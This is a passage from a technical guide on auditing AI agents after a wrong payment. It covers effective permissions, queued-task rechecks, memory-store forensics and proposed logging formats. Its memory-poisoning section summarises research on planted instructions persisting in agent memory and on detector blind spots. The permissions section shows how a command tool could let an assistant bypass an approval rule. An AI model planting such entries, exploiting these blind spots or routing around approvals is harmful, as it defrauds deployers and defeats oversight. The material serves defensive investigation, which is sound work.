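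An inspector who can't pause the system can check for changes after the first reading. Google Cloud's reference limits an A2A listing to 100 tasks a page and describes no way to freeze the list between pages. The inspector can note the time, read all the pages, then request every task whose status has changed since. MCP tasks also need a second check, because a server may accept an answer before the task's visible status reflects it, so a payment the bookkeeper has just approved can still look unapproved.

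### What the agent is able to do

A list of pending tasks shows what the agent is due to attempt. Whether it will succeed, and what else it could do along the way, depends on its permissions. Configured permission is what the settings state. Effective permission is what the agent can do in practice when all the controls act together, and for most agents these include:

- The tool list, which determines the actions the model can request.
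- Account scopes, the limits that a service such as a bank or mail host places on a login.
- Inherited credentials, meaning logins the agent can use because it runs under a person's account or on a machine where they are stored.
- Network reach, the set of computers the agent's machine can connect to.
- Approval rules, which make some actions depend on a person's consent.

An action is within the agent's effective permission if there is at least one route to it on which every control lets it through. If R is the set of routes and P(r, c) is the set of actions that control c allows on route r, the effective permission is

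E = ⋃ over r in R of ( ⋂ over c on r of P(r, c) ).

Adding a control to a route can only reduce what the agent can do by that route, while what it can do overall can only increase when it gains another route.

Suppose the furniture maker's bank login allows payments of up to €50,000, but the scaffold requires approval for any payment above €10,000. Somebody has also given the assistant a tool for running commands, so that it can convert suppliers' PDF invoices. If that tool can read the file containing the bank login, and the machine can connect to the bank, the assistant could bypass the scaffold and pay €50,000 without approval, while the settings page would still show a limit of €10,000.

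The firm could close this second route by moving the login somewhere the tool can't read or by cutting off the tool's network access. OpenClaw, for example, can run commands in an isolated container with no network and read-only system files. The firm could also ask the bank to enforce the approval rule. The rule would then apply to every route that uses that login, and the inspector would have fewer routes to check.

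Delegation makes it harder to work out what an agent could do. Kuehlewind and Birkholz expect a subagent to receive narrower authority than the agent that started it, and their delegation records would show the scope and expiry time of that authority. A deployer cannot list the tools of an outside A2A agent, so it cannot work out everything its own agent could cause by sending that agent requests. The outside agent publishes a card describing its skills, but Google Cloud's reference calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". For example, a haulier's agent whose card mentions only collections may also be able to cancel orders.

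An inspector can test some of these conclusions with harmless actions on a copy of the system, such as trying to connect to the bank from the command tool without sending a payment. If the attempt fails, a control is working on that route, but the inspector still needs to check the others.

### Establishing permissions on a past date

Someone investigating the March payment needs the permissions that applied that night, which may be quite different from the current settings. The evidence for each control is usually in a different place.

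| Control | Evidence for a past date | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Dated copies of the configuration; tool lists in runtime logs | What each tool's code could do at the time |
| Account scopes | The service's history of grants and withdrawals | Access that outlasted a withdrawal |
| Inherited credentials | Backups of the machine; access logs from the credential vault | Logins in files that no backup includes |
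| Network reach | Dated firewall and proxy rules | Temporary exceptions |
| Approval rules | Dated settings; the list of past approvals | Who could approve on the approver's behalf |

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose an Authorization Transition Record for every change in permission, including grants, approvals, reductions, withdrawals and expiries. Each record would contain the old permissions, the new ones, the cause and the person or program responsible. To find the permissions in force on a given date, an investigator would start with the first grant and apply each change in order up to that date. In their sample record, a user's approval at 10:02 adds permission to write to a calendar to the existing permission to read it.

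Kuehlewind and Birkholz's other sample records show how an auditor might use this. All of them have the same trace identifier. One shows an agent creating a calendar event at 10:00, two minutes before the approval. Another shows the same agent giving a subagent permission to send email, which isn't among the agent's own listed permissions. The samples illustrate the format, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz probably didn't mean them to describe one sequence of events. In a real case, an auditor would have to explain both discrepancies. The agent might have had an earlier grant that the records omit, or the service might have let it act without permission.

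Without such records, the investigator has to approximate. OpenClaw's dated configuration copies, described in the previous section, help with the settings, and its runtime logs can reveal tools that somebody has since removed from the agent. These sources cover only the agent's side. The bank has a separate record of what the login could do, and the furniture maker may have to ask for it.

An assistant may still have access after someone withdraws its permission. Many services issue access tokens, which are temporary electronic passes, and some accept a token until it expires without checking for a withdrawal. If the furniture maker withdrew the assistant's access at 5:00 and its token expired at 6:00, the assistant might have had another hour of access. An investigator should record both times.

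A successful payment proves only that the assistant could make that payment that night. A settings file from the week before suggests what else it could do, provided nobody changed the file in the meantime and the assistant had no access by another route. If the assistant never attempted a larger payment, its action logs can't show whether one would have gone through.

### When permissions change while a payment waits

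Suppose the assistant made the wrong payment on March 10. On March 24 it queued a €7,200 payment to the same wrong account for another invoice from the same supplier. That payment was due on April 2. The supplier called on March 31, and that afternoon the firm lowered the approval limit from €10,000 to €5,000.

If the software checks the limit only when it adds a payment to the queue, the €7,200 will go out on April 2 without anyone looking at it, because it was within the limit on March 24. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The firm might believe that its new limit applies to every payment made from April 1 onward, when it applies only to payments queued after the change. If the software checks again when it makes the payment, the bookkeeper will have to approve it.

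Checking only at the time of payment has its own risk. A bookkeeper might deliberately leave a €12,000 payment unapproved because of doubts about the invoice. If a manager then raises the limit to €15,000, the software might release the payment automatically. This would comply with the rules in force at the time, even though the only person who had examined the payment had chosen not to approve it. A safer design would check both when the payment is queued and when it is made, and apply the stricter result, though this would delay some payments.

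The data can change as well as the permission. If the queue stores only the supplier's name and the assistant looks up the account number at the time of payment, the bookkeeper may approve a payment to one account and the bank may send it to another. An approval is much better evidence if it includes the amount and account number and the software refuses to pay when either has changed.

For each pending payment, an inspector should therefore record:

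- the permission in force when the assistant queued it;
- the permission in force now;
- which of these the software will check, and when;
- which details are fixed, and which the assistant will look up later.

Neither the A2A task nor the MCP task has a standard field for the first two. The action record in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft includes the scope and expiry of the permission in use when the action takes effect, and the draft's transition records would supply the earlier state.

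### Measuring excess permission

An agent has excess permissions if it can do things that its job doesn't require. The usual way to estimate this is to compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used over some period. If the purchasing assistant held 40 separate permissions and used 12 of them in 90 days, the other 28, or 70%, would be candidates for removal.

Such a percentage is easy to misread. Ninety days may not include the year-end accounts, which might require several of the unused permissions. Permission to run any command counts as one item, although it can be more dangerous than the other 39 together. The comparison would also class it as necessary, because the assistant probably used it to convert invoices. The count also depends on which permissions the auditor lists. An audit that covered only the tool list would miss the most serious excess permission in this example,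 the bank login stored in a file the assistant can read.

A more useful measurement would list the effective permissions and record which task needs each one and how much harm it could do. For the furniture maker, the important result might be that the assistant can pay €50,000 when its largest routine invoice is €9,000. Two firms could report the same percentage of unused permissions but stand to lose very different amounts, so an auditor comparing them should ask for the underlying lists.

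### What an inventory can miss

Some pending work is not in any queue. OpenClaw can leave a reminder in `HEARTBEAT.md`, and any agent that keeps notes can write "pay the sawmill's deposit on Friday" in them. An outside A2A agent can cause the same problem by replying "we'll collect it tomorrow" in a plain message, which creates no task. The inspector therefore has to check the agent's notes and recent messages for promises, dates and conditions such as "once the delivery arrives". It is uncertain whether the agent will act on such a line, because that depends on the model reading it and taking the action. The inventory should include the line and state that uncertainty.

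The inspector can also miss schedules held at a provider. If the furniture maker uses Anthropic's scheduled deployments, a search of the firm's own machines would not find them. They could keep running after the firm has shut down its server or after the employee who created them has left. The inspector needs the list of schedules from every provider account, including any that employees opened themselves. For a firm of this size, the payment records for software subscriptions are a reasonable place to look for such accounts.

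Shared credentials make it hard to tell who did what. If the bookkeeper and the assistant use the same bank login, the bank's log shows one customer, and the firm has to separate their actions by time, by network address or by comparing the log with the assistant's transcript. The firm also can't withdraw the assistant's access without locking out the bookkeeper, so it may delay doing so. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend that each agent have its own short-lived credential, preferably one that identifies it as an AI agent. The firm could then tell the two apart in the bank's log, provided the assistant could not also use the bookkeeper's login.

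A tool may permit more than its label suggests. A tool called "read supplier emails" might use a mail login that can also send and delete messages. If the tool's code only reads, the agent can't send or delete messages through that tool, but another tool that can read the stored login could use all of its permissions. To find such cases, an inspector has to compare the description of each tool that the model receives, the actions the tool's code can perform, and the scope of the login it uses. The description is the easiest to obtain but the weakest evidence of what the agent could do.

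## Stored memory and the information behind a decision

The purchasing assistant had permission to make the payment on March 10, but it took the account number from its memory store. To explain the payment, an investigator has to establish what the store contained that night, which entries reached the model, and where those entries came from.

Suppose the store has a bank-details entry for each supplier, and the timber supplier's entry has the following history.

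| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| January 12, 10:05 a.m. | The bookkeeper enters an account ending in 2210 |
| March 3, 2:14 a.m. | The assistant reads an email announcing new bank details and changes the account to one ending in 4471 |
| March 10, 2:20 a.m. | The assistant pays €8,400 into the account ending in 4471 |
| March 31, 3:40 p.m. | The bookkeeper changes the entry back to 2210 |
| April 1, 9:00 a.m. | An investigator copies the memory store |

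The investigator's copy shows the correct account. Anyone who relied on that copy would think the assistant had ignored its records, when in fact it had followed them.

### How an entry gets from one run to another

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five open-source memory systems by running each through the same cycle. Before a session, the system searches the memory left by earlier sessions and adds what it finds to the user's request. The agent then carries out the task. When the session ends, the system updates the memory from the record of that session. In symbols,

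cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ) and Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ),

where xₜ is the request in session t, ρ is the search, cₜ is the text it returns, τₜ is the record of the session, U is the update, and Mₜ is the memory afterwards.

In this cycle the agent acts on the memory left by the previous session, so even a copy made minutes after a payment may differ from what the agent used. Other agents, including the purchasing assistant, also write to memory during a task, so for them the investigator needs to know the order of reads and writes within the session.

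The update can change the text considerably. Of the five systems, Mem0 uses a language model to extract separate facts from a session, A-MEM writes linked notes, and Graphiti builds a network of things and the relations between them. Yang and colleagues added a false instruction to something the agent read in its first task, then checked the memory. Mem0 had saved the instruction in some form in only 61% of runs, possibly because its extraction step dropped it in the rest, while the other four systems had saved it in more than 97%. So even if a sentence isn't in memory, the agent may have read it.

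Systems also differ in how they find entries. The simplest arrangement is a folder of text files. In the hosted memory described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the folder appears inside the agent's sandbox, the system prompt gives its location, and the agent opens the files with its ordinary tools. A database can look up an exact value, such as a supplier number. For looser searches, many systems convert each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for entries whose embeddings are close to that of the request.

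The model can then request an entry with a tool call, or the scaffold can insert it into the context window before the model starts. The model receives the same text either way, but the transcript contains a tool call only if the model requested the entry.

### Why a search finds one entry and misses another

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a request with embedding q and a memory entry with embedding m,

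similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in q by the matching number in m and adds the results. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q, and ‖m‖ is the same for m. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no readable meaning, but this example uses three. In order, they measure how much a text concerns the timber supplier, payments and office procedures. The request "pay the timber supplier's invoice" has the embedding (3, 2, 0).

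| Memory entry | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Timber supplier: account ending 4471" | (3, 3, 0) | 15 / (3.61 × 4.24) | 0.98 |
| "Timber supplier delivers on Thursdays" | (3, 0, 1) | 9 / (3.61 × 3.16) | 0.79 |
| "Phone a supplier before using new bank details" | (1, 2, 3) | 7 / (3.61 × 3.74) | 0.52 |

If the system returns the two closest entries, the model receives the altered account number and the delivery day, but not the rule that might have led to a phone call. An inspector who found the rule in the memory store could wrongly conclude that the assistant had ignored it.

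Some systems also favour recent entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes scores that decay with the age of a memory. A simple version multiplies the similarity by e^(−age/T), where T sets how fast the score decays. If T is 90 days, the altered entry, which was seven days old on March 10, scores 0.98 × 0.93 = 0.91. A phone rule written a year earlier scores 0.52 × 0.02 = 0.01.

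With this formula, time alone doesn't change the order of the entries, because all the scores shrink at the same rate. But entries added after March 10 could push older ones out of the top two. To repeat the search accurately, an investigator needs the memory as it was that night, the same embedding model, the same request, the scoring formula and the number of results.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, Graphiti saved the false instruction in 98% of runs, but its searches returned it in only 33% of later tasks, compared with 90% for A-MEM. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it returned. When a search did return the instruction, the agent followed it about a quarter of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0. An investigator who finds a false entry therefore still has to show that the agent received it and that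 it changed the agent's action.

### Establishing what the memory contained at the time

The most direct evidence is a saved version of each entry. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, every change to an entry in the company's hosted memory adds a version that records the kind of change and the user, API key, service account or agent session that made it. The version from March 3 would show the account ending in 4471 and identify the session that wrote it, but not the person who started the session or the email that prompted the change. The investigator would have to read the session's transcript to find the email.

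Another method is to keep a journal of changes. To rebuild the memory at a chosen moment, the investigator starts with an empty store and applies every change up to that moment. For the timber supplier, the changes before 2:20 a.m. on March 10 were made on January 12 and March 3, so the rebuilt memory contains the account ending in 4471. *ChronoMem* (2026) combines such a journal with snapshots of the whole memory, so a system can return to an earlier version.

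*How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?*, a guide from the software vendor Akka, describes this kind of reconstruction as exact. That can be true only if every change goes through the journal. Akka also says its software can mask personal data before writing an event. If it masked the bank details, the investigator would recover a masked number instead of the one the assistant used.

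A history of changes may still not show whether an entry was wrong at the time. Suppose the supplier really had moved to the account ending in 4471 and then moved back on March 20. The payment on March 10 would have been correct. In a simple history, this looks the same as a false entry that the bookkeeper later corrected, because in both cases the store contained 4471 and then 2210.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) separates the two cases by recording both when each fact was true in the world (valid time) and when the system learned it (record time). An investigator can then look up which account the store gave on March 10 and which account the firm now believes was right on that date. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that creates a new version at every update and permanently keeps the old text and its embedding.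 The investigator can use the old embedding to repeat the original search.

To establish what the model received, an investigator needs a record of what was retrieved as well as the contents of the store. A good retrieval record would list the search request, the version of each entry returned, the scores, and the text the scaffold inserted. If nobody logged the results, the investigator can run the search again, but can then only infer what the model received, and the inference depends on having the right settings. *Always-On Agents* found 88 works on auditing agent state and judged the research sparse and shallow. Its explanation is that an auditor can trace a past action only if the system saved the origin of each record at the time.

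Compaction can also remove information during a run. If the assistant had read the phone rule at 2:02 a.m. and the scaffold had compacted the conversation at 2:15, the transcript would show that the assistant had read the rule, but the model might no longer have had it by the time of a payment at 2:20. An investigator should mark every compaction on the timeline and assume the model still had earlier text only if the summary preserved it.

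| Record | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current copy of memory | Today's entries | Anything changed or deleted since the decision |
| Versions of entries | Past contents and who changed them | Expired versions; whether the model received the entry |
| Journal of changes | The whole store at a chosen moment | Changes made outside the journal; masked data |
| Retrieval record | Entries the search returned | Entries the scaffold dropped before the model acted |
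| Compaction record | When a summary replaced earlier text | The contents of the summary, if the provider encrypts it |

### Looking for planted entries

Memory poisoning means planting false entries in an agent's memory to steer its later runs. The March 3 email may have been an attempt at this, or it may have come from a supplier's employee who typed the wrong number. The investigator starts with the bad payment and has to find the entry that led to it, the source of that entry, and any copies of the entry.

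The wording of an entry may reveal little about whether it is harmful. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories before paying. One looked suspicious on several automatic measures but was harmless. Another looked routine but contained a false payment address, and the harmful action changed only when the researchers neutralised that entry. The altered bank details at the furniture maker would look just as ordinary.

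Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested whether the sequence of tool calls can reveal an attack. In the experiments, an agent read a document containing a malicious instruction and saved the instruction to memory. In a later session, it recalled the instruction and sent material to an outside address. The detector checked for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. It could see which tools the agent used and when, but not the contents of the memory or the messages.

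This pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks in which the agent could get the address only through a logged memory tool. The attacks covered four models but only 87 distinct scenarios, and Leong calculates that none of the eight test groups was varied enough to rule out an exception rate of 10%.

Harmless tasks produced the same pattern. In a test of 13 models with 4,160 runs, the false-positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alerts would be real. Checking the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two checks combined still flagged 45%. Leong had recommended the signature as a first filter but has now withdrawn that advice.

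The signature also disappears when the scaffold inserts the memory itself. In a comparison on one model, the detector flagged all 39 attacks that used a memory tool and none of the 57 in which the scaffold inserted the entry. It could not have flagged the second group, because those attacks involved no memory call. This shows that such an attack can succeed undetected, but not how common that would be. A deployer can remove the blind spot by logging the scaffold's own searches as separate events. Leong's tasks were simulations, and no other laboratory has yet reproduced the findings.

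The assistant at the furniture maker looks up bank details before every payment, so a detector like this would be useless as an alarm there. The logged lookup could still show afterwards which entry the assistant read.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works backwards from a harmful result. It scores each memory entry on how much the harm falls when the task is rerun without it, and on how strongly it contradicts similar entries. It then removes the entries with the highest combined scores. In a question-answering test on GPT-4o, where 20% of the memory entries were false, this cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero. In a shopping test with 15% false entries, the rate fell from 83.3% to zero.

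These results hold only under narrow conditions. When 25% of the entries in the first test were false, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after the removal, because the false entries supported one another and no longer stood out. The outcome also depended heavily on the weights of the two scores. With the rerun score's weight raised from 0.6 to 0.8, the attack succeeded 29% of the time in the first test. For another model, DeepSeek, the paper reports 10% in one table and zero in another for what appears to be the same test. The method is a reasonable way to choose which entries to examine first, but I wouldn't let it delete evidence automatically.

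The recorded source of an entry can be more useful than its wording. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, the channel it came through, a trust score and a list of later changes. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven ways to clean a memory store containing 30 false entries. The best method deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64, on a scale where doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. It failed on false instructions embedded in genuine entries from trusted sources, as did every other automatic method that kept the rest of the store. If the furniture maker's system trusted all email from known suppliers, it would also trust a message from the timber supplier's hijacked mailbox.

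These source fields are also only as reliable as the store that contains them. *MemMark* (2026) points out that anyone who can alter a memory may be able to alter its provenance too. An investigator should therefore compare the fields with a record outside the store, such as the mail server's copy of the email.

Finding the original entry may not be enough, because agents can copy false information into new entries. Yang and colleagues looked at the later tasks in which A-MEM returned false material. In 8% of them, the search found only copies or rewritten versions of the original entry, and in another 32% it found the original as well. *MemSecBench* (2026) also describes the opposite mistake, in which a repair removes sound entries along with the false one. The furniture maker should search its memory for the account number ending in 4471, including in summaries of past payments, before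 treating the correction as complete.

### Storage that an auditor cannot read directly

Storage is closed if an auditor can't open or understand its contents without someone else's help. Memory hosted by a provider may be closed only to outsiders. The furniture maker could list and read the entries through Anthropic's API, but the unpaid timber supplier could not. Encrypted items, such as those in Codex's compacted conversations and some providers' reasoning data, are closed to the deployer as well. The deployer can confirm that such an item exists and where it falls in the sequence, and can read any surviving text from before the compaction, but can't check what the item preserved.

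Embeddings without their source text are a partial exception, because software can sometimes guess the text. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, used Vec2Text, a program that proposes a text, compares its embedding with the stored one and revises the text to bring the two closer. The program recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from the embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes or from embeddings made with OpenAI's software, although further training on medical text improved the results for the notes.

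Recovered text is a lead that needs confirmation. When the researchers gave the program 200 lists of random numbers, 42% of its outputs contained a person's name, and none of the names was correct. In another test, on invented medical records, the program recovered no record numbers or dates of birth, so it would probably fail on a bank account number too.

An investigator who already suspects a particular wording can do better by running the suspected sentence through the same embedding model and comparing the result with the stored embedding. A near-perfect match would support the suspicion, but a sentence with one different digit in an account number might score almost as high, so the investigator should also test other account numbers.

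### What remains after deletion

Many databases delete an entry by marking it so that searches skip it, but leave the data on disk. Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 Wikipedia entries into each of three vector databases, which store and search embeddings, and marked 500 in each as deleted. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted entries, but the researchers extracted all 500 of their embeddings from its index file. The type of FAISS index they tested had no working delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format, but inferred that the data remained because the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

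Backups can preserve the same material. The researchers recovered text equally well from a backup, and rebuilding the live index does not change earlier copies. An investigator should therefore ask for the index files and backups as well as an export of the visible entries.

The original index also matters for repeating a search. In ChromaDB and FAISS, deleted entries stay in the network of links that the software follows to find close matches. In a FAISS test with 1,000 entries, the researchers took 50 deleted entries and ran searches close to them, and 95% of the result lists differed depending on whether the deleted entries were still in the index. Someone who rebuilt an index from the surviving text might get results that the agent never saw.

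Anthropic's hosted memory keeps a more orderly record of changes. When someone deletes an entry, the service adds a version marked "deleted", and the previous version still shows what the entry contained for as long as Anthropic retains it. Redacting a version removes its text, path, size and hash (a digital fingerprint of the contents), but the version remains, with the time of the redaction. Deleting the whole store removes all its versions. A firm can preserve a store by archiving it, which, according to i-SCOOP, makes it permanently read-only. The assistant could not use an archived store in new sessions, so the firm would need to prepare a corrected replacement before the next nightly run.

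### Exporting, asking and testing

An export is usually the best starting point. It should include every version, because exporting only the current entries would repeat the mistake of the April 1 copy. An Anthropic session can use up to eight memory stores, and the false account number could be in any of them, so the auditor should take the list of stores from the session's settings. If the system overwrites entries, an export still helps because the auditor can compare it with old backups and transcripts.

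Asking the agent what it remembers is quick, but the answer is weak evidence. If an investigator asked the purchasing assistant on April 1 for the timber supplier's account, it would probably give the number ending in 2210. That answer would be correct but would reveal nothing about March 10. The search returns only the closest matches, so a question about changed bank details might not retrieve the relevant entry. The model can also invent a plausible answer to fill a gap. In Leong's experiments, models sometimes tried to retrieve entries that did not exist, using names they had made up from the malicious instruction.

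The interview can alter the evidence. In the cycle that Yang and colleagues used, the system updates its memory after every session, so the investigator's questions and the agent's guesses could become new entries. The investigator should export the memory first, question a copy of the agent, and check any entry it mentions against the export.

A controlled test can show whether stored memory affects an agent's behavior, even when the auditor can't open the memory. The auditor adds a harmless, distinctive entry to a copy of the system, such as a delivery rule for an invented supplier, and starts a new session with a related task. If the agent applies the rule, the memory persisted and reached the model. The auditor can then delete the entry through the normal controls and repeat the task to see whether the deletion took effect. The auditor should run each test several times.

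In one such test, Leong changed only the contents of the memory store and kept the request and the text in the context window the same. The agent retrieved the malicious instruction from memory in all 108 trials when the store contained it and in none of 108 when it didn't. An earlier version of the paper suggested that agents made fewer lookups because they could already see the instruction, but Leong withdrew that explanation after the test.

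The copy should contain a realistic amount of other memory. Yang and colleagues repeated their tests after loading each system with about 50 earlier conversations. Letta, one of the five systems, then retrieved the false instruction in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and its agent never acted on it. An auditor who tested a nearly empty copy of the furniture maker's system could therefore greatly overestimate how often the altered entry reached the model.

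## What agent logs record and the formats proposed for them

Someone investigating the March 10 payment may have the altered memory entry and the bank's record of the transfer, but no evidence that the alteration led to the payment. A log can provide that evidence. The scaffold or another system writes the log separately from the transcript, adding an entry for each action the assistant takes.

### The minimum record

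To connect a request to its effects, a log entry needs to record the agent and model versions, the task and its parent task, the tool call and its result, the person or rule that authorised the action, the stored state the agent read and changed, the time, and the outcome. This is an invented entry for the payment.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 0310-047 |
| Time | 2026-03-10, 02:20:07 to 02:20:09, UTC+1 |
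| Agent | Purchasing assistant 3.2, configuration 118 |
| Model | Provider's version of 2026-01-15 |
| Task | PAY-17, invoice 2291 from the timber supplier |
| Parent task | NIGHT-0310, started by the 2 a.m. schedule |
| Tool call | Submit payment: €8,400 to the account ending in 4471 |
| Authorised by | Rule 4: no approval needed up to €10,000 |
| State read | Supplier's bank details, version 2, written by NIGHT-0303 |
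| State written | PAY-17 changed from "new" to "submitted" in the payment queue |
| Result | Bank reference B-77120 |
| Outcome | Accepted; transfer due that morning |

An investigator could find this entry by searching the log for the bank's reference number, and see that the assistant used version 2 of the bank details. They could then trace version 2 to the run that wrote it, NIGHT-0303, and from there to the email of March 3. Without the "state read" field, the log would show an ordinary payment under a valid rule, with nothing to connect it to the email.

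The outcome is "accepted" because the bank makes its transfers later in the morning. The log needs another entry with the same task number to show whether the money left.

The timing of the entry also matters. If the scaffold waits for the bank's reply, a crash before it writes the entry could leave a payment unrecorded. If it writes only before the payment, the log shows what the assistant was about to do but not what happened. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that requires an entry before any payment by an AI system that is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, with another expected afterwards. The purchasing assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, but two entries per payment would still be useful.

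### Where the formats stand

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats programmers use to follow a request through several programs. The whole request is called a trace, and each timed step within it is called a span. The project's conventions for generative AI name the fields for model calls, agent runs and tool calls. Monitoring products already supported these conventions in 2025, although the project still labelled them as in development and had renamed some fields between versions.

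Sharif's format and the auditing architecture from Kuehlewind and Birkholz have much weaker standing. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) without its endorsement. The IETF's status page for the first version of Sharif's draft listed no working group or other stream behind it. The current version, from August 2026, expires on February 19, 2027, and the Kuehlewind and Birkholz draft expires on November 19, 2026. Sharif thanks developers who built production software on the first version but doesn't name them, so it is hard to tell how many firms use the format. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders.

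The formal standards are further along. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is a draft international standard on AI system logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached its final draft. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a European companion that builds on it, went out for comment on May 28. Companies that follow a standard officially cited by the European Commission are presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first standard to get that status covers quality management, so any logging standard would get it later.

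Sharif's draft includes a table matching its fields to these rules, but a firm should check the table before relying on it. Sharif gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty for high-risk systems, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that an amendment in July moved the earliest date to December 2, 2027. Sharif also gives the wrong titles for both logging standards, describing the ISO/IEC standard as one on life-cycle processes and the European standard as one on transparency.

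### Field by field

The table compares the minimum fields with OpenTelemetry's conventions as of 2025 and with the two Internet-Drafts. Its entries for Kuehlewind and Birkholz are based on their sample action record.

| Minimum field | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Kuehlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent version | General field for the software's version | Required | Absent |
| Model version | Model requested and model that replied | Optional | Absent |
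| Task and parent | Trace, span and parent span | Session and preceding record | Trace and the event that led to this one |
| Tool call | Tool name and call number; arguments optional | Tool name; hash of the arguments | Service and operation |
| Result | Optional | Hash of the response | Absent |
| Authority | No dedicated field | Optional reference to a policy | Scope, expiry and chain of delegation |
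| Time | Start and end | Required, with a label for before, during or after the action | Required |
| Outcome | Error status | Required, one of five values | Absent |

The hashes are digital fingerprints, so nobody can read the arguments or responses directly from them.

Sharif's format and Kuehlewind and Birkholz's format both have a parent field, but they define it differently. In Sharif's, the parent is the previous record in the session. If an assistant read an email, looked up a delivery date and then submitted a payment, the payment's parent would be the record of the delivery date lookup. Kuehlewind and Birkholz use the parent for the event that prompted the action, such as a user's instruction. An investigator using Sharif's format has to find what prompted an action through other links, such as the optional one from a payment to the decision that authorised it.

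Sharif's sample log, for a £500 transfer, has a mistake that real systems could easily repeat. One record is labelled as written before a sanctions check, but it includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could only be known afterwards. Either the software added the duration later or the label is wrong, and Sharif's rules treat a wrong label as a violation.

The ISO/IEC draft is organised around triggers, the events that should cause a system to write an entry, so it doesn't fit in the table. The triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, drift in the model's behaviour, and human oversight. The draft separates required from recommended information. Its annex gives a data structure only as an example, so two firms could both follow the standard and produce logs that the same software can't read.

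### Memory reads and writes

None of the four has a dedicated record for memory. OpenTelemetry's 2025 conventions had no memory operation. A memory lookup would appear as a tool call if the model requested it, or as a database query if the programmers had also instrumented the database. If the scaffold inserted the memory entry from a text file, the trace might contain no record of it.

Sharif's format has seven types of record: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a person, errors, and changes such as the start of a session. When the assistant used a memory tool to change the supplier's bank details on March 3, a log in this format would have recorded the tool's name and a hash. The firm could add its own field for the memory entry and its version, since Sharif asks other software to preserve fields it doesn't recognise, but an outside auditor's software couldn't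 interpret that field.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each service to record requests as it receives them, independently of the agent. If a separate service hosted the memory store, its records would include reads and writes, including those the scaffold made without involving the model. A folder of files on the furniture maker's own server would have no such records unless somebody set up logging.

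The European draft defines an event much more broadly, as any change of state. Altered bank details would count, but the system wouldn't necessarily have to log them. The provider chooses which events to log largely by analysing hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN counts damage to property as harm only when it can lead to injury or interfere with those rights, so an €8,400 loss to a timber company might not count as harm.

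### Queue changes

OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for message queues, which cover sending, receiving and processing a message. Logs that follow them could show when the assistant added a payment to a queue and when a worker picked it up, but the conventions have no standard way to record that somebody changed the due date or that the payment waited two days for the bookkeeper.

In Sharif's format, a session's first record can give "scheduled" as its trigger, and a delegation record identifies the agent that received a task. No record type covers adding, editing or cancelling a queued item, so an inspector couldn't use the format alone to compare the tasks created in a week with those that ended. The records that Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose would show delegations and approvals, but an item waiting in a queue produces no record until something acts on it.

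CEN's definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't occur. This is useful for queues, because a scheduled payment that never ran would count as an event. To log it, the system needs a separate program that tracks what should have happened by a certain time.

### Content or only metadata

Metadata is information about an event, such as its time, tool and size, while content is the text or data involved. OpenTelemetry can hold either, but its conventions advise leaving content out by default. An operator can choose to include prompts, replies and tool data in the trace, or store them elsewhere and put a reference in the trace.

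Sharif prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log and requires hashes instead. An operator who wants the text has to keep it in a separate system and link it by record number. Names or account numbers could still enter the log through error messages and a person's reasons for overriding the agent, which are free text. The prohibition also excludes facts that an investigator would want. In the sample log, the £500 is visible only because it appears as the "cost estimate", and the recipient isn't visible.

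Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose more flexible interaction records, which cover prompts and replies but can contain a hash of the conversation while the deployer keeps the text. They also prefer hashes for tool results, and would allow encrypted text that only a chosen auditor can read.

A hash is most useful when a copy of the data survives somewhere. An investigator can hash the copy and compare the result with the logged hash to confirm that the copy matches what the agent handled. If no copy survives, the investigator can still test guesses. Someone who knew every other detail of the March payment could hash it once with the account ending in 2210 and once with the one ending in 4471, and see which matched. This would not work for the text of a forgotten email, which could have been worded in too many ways to guess.

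### Why a log can follow a format and still be sparse

A log format defines what an entry looks like, but it may leave the operator to set whether the software writes an entry and how long it keeps it.

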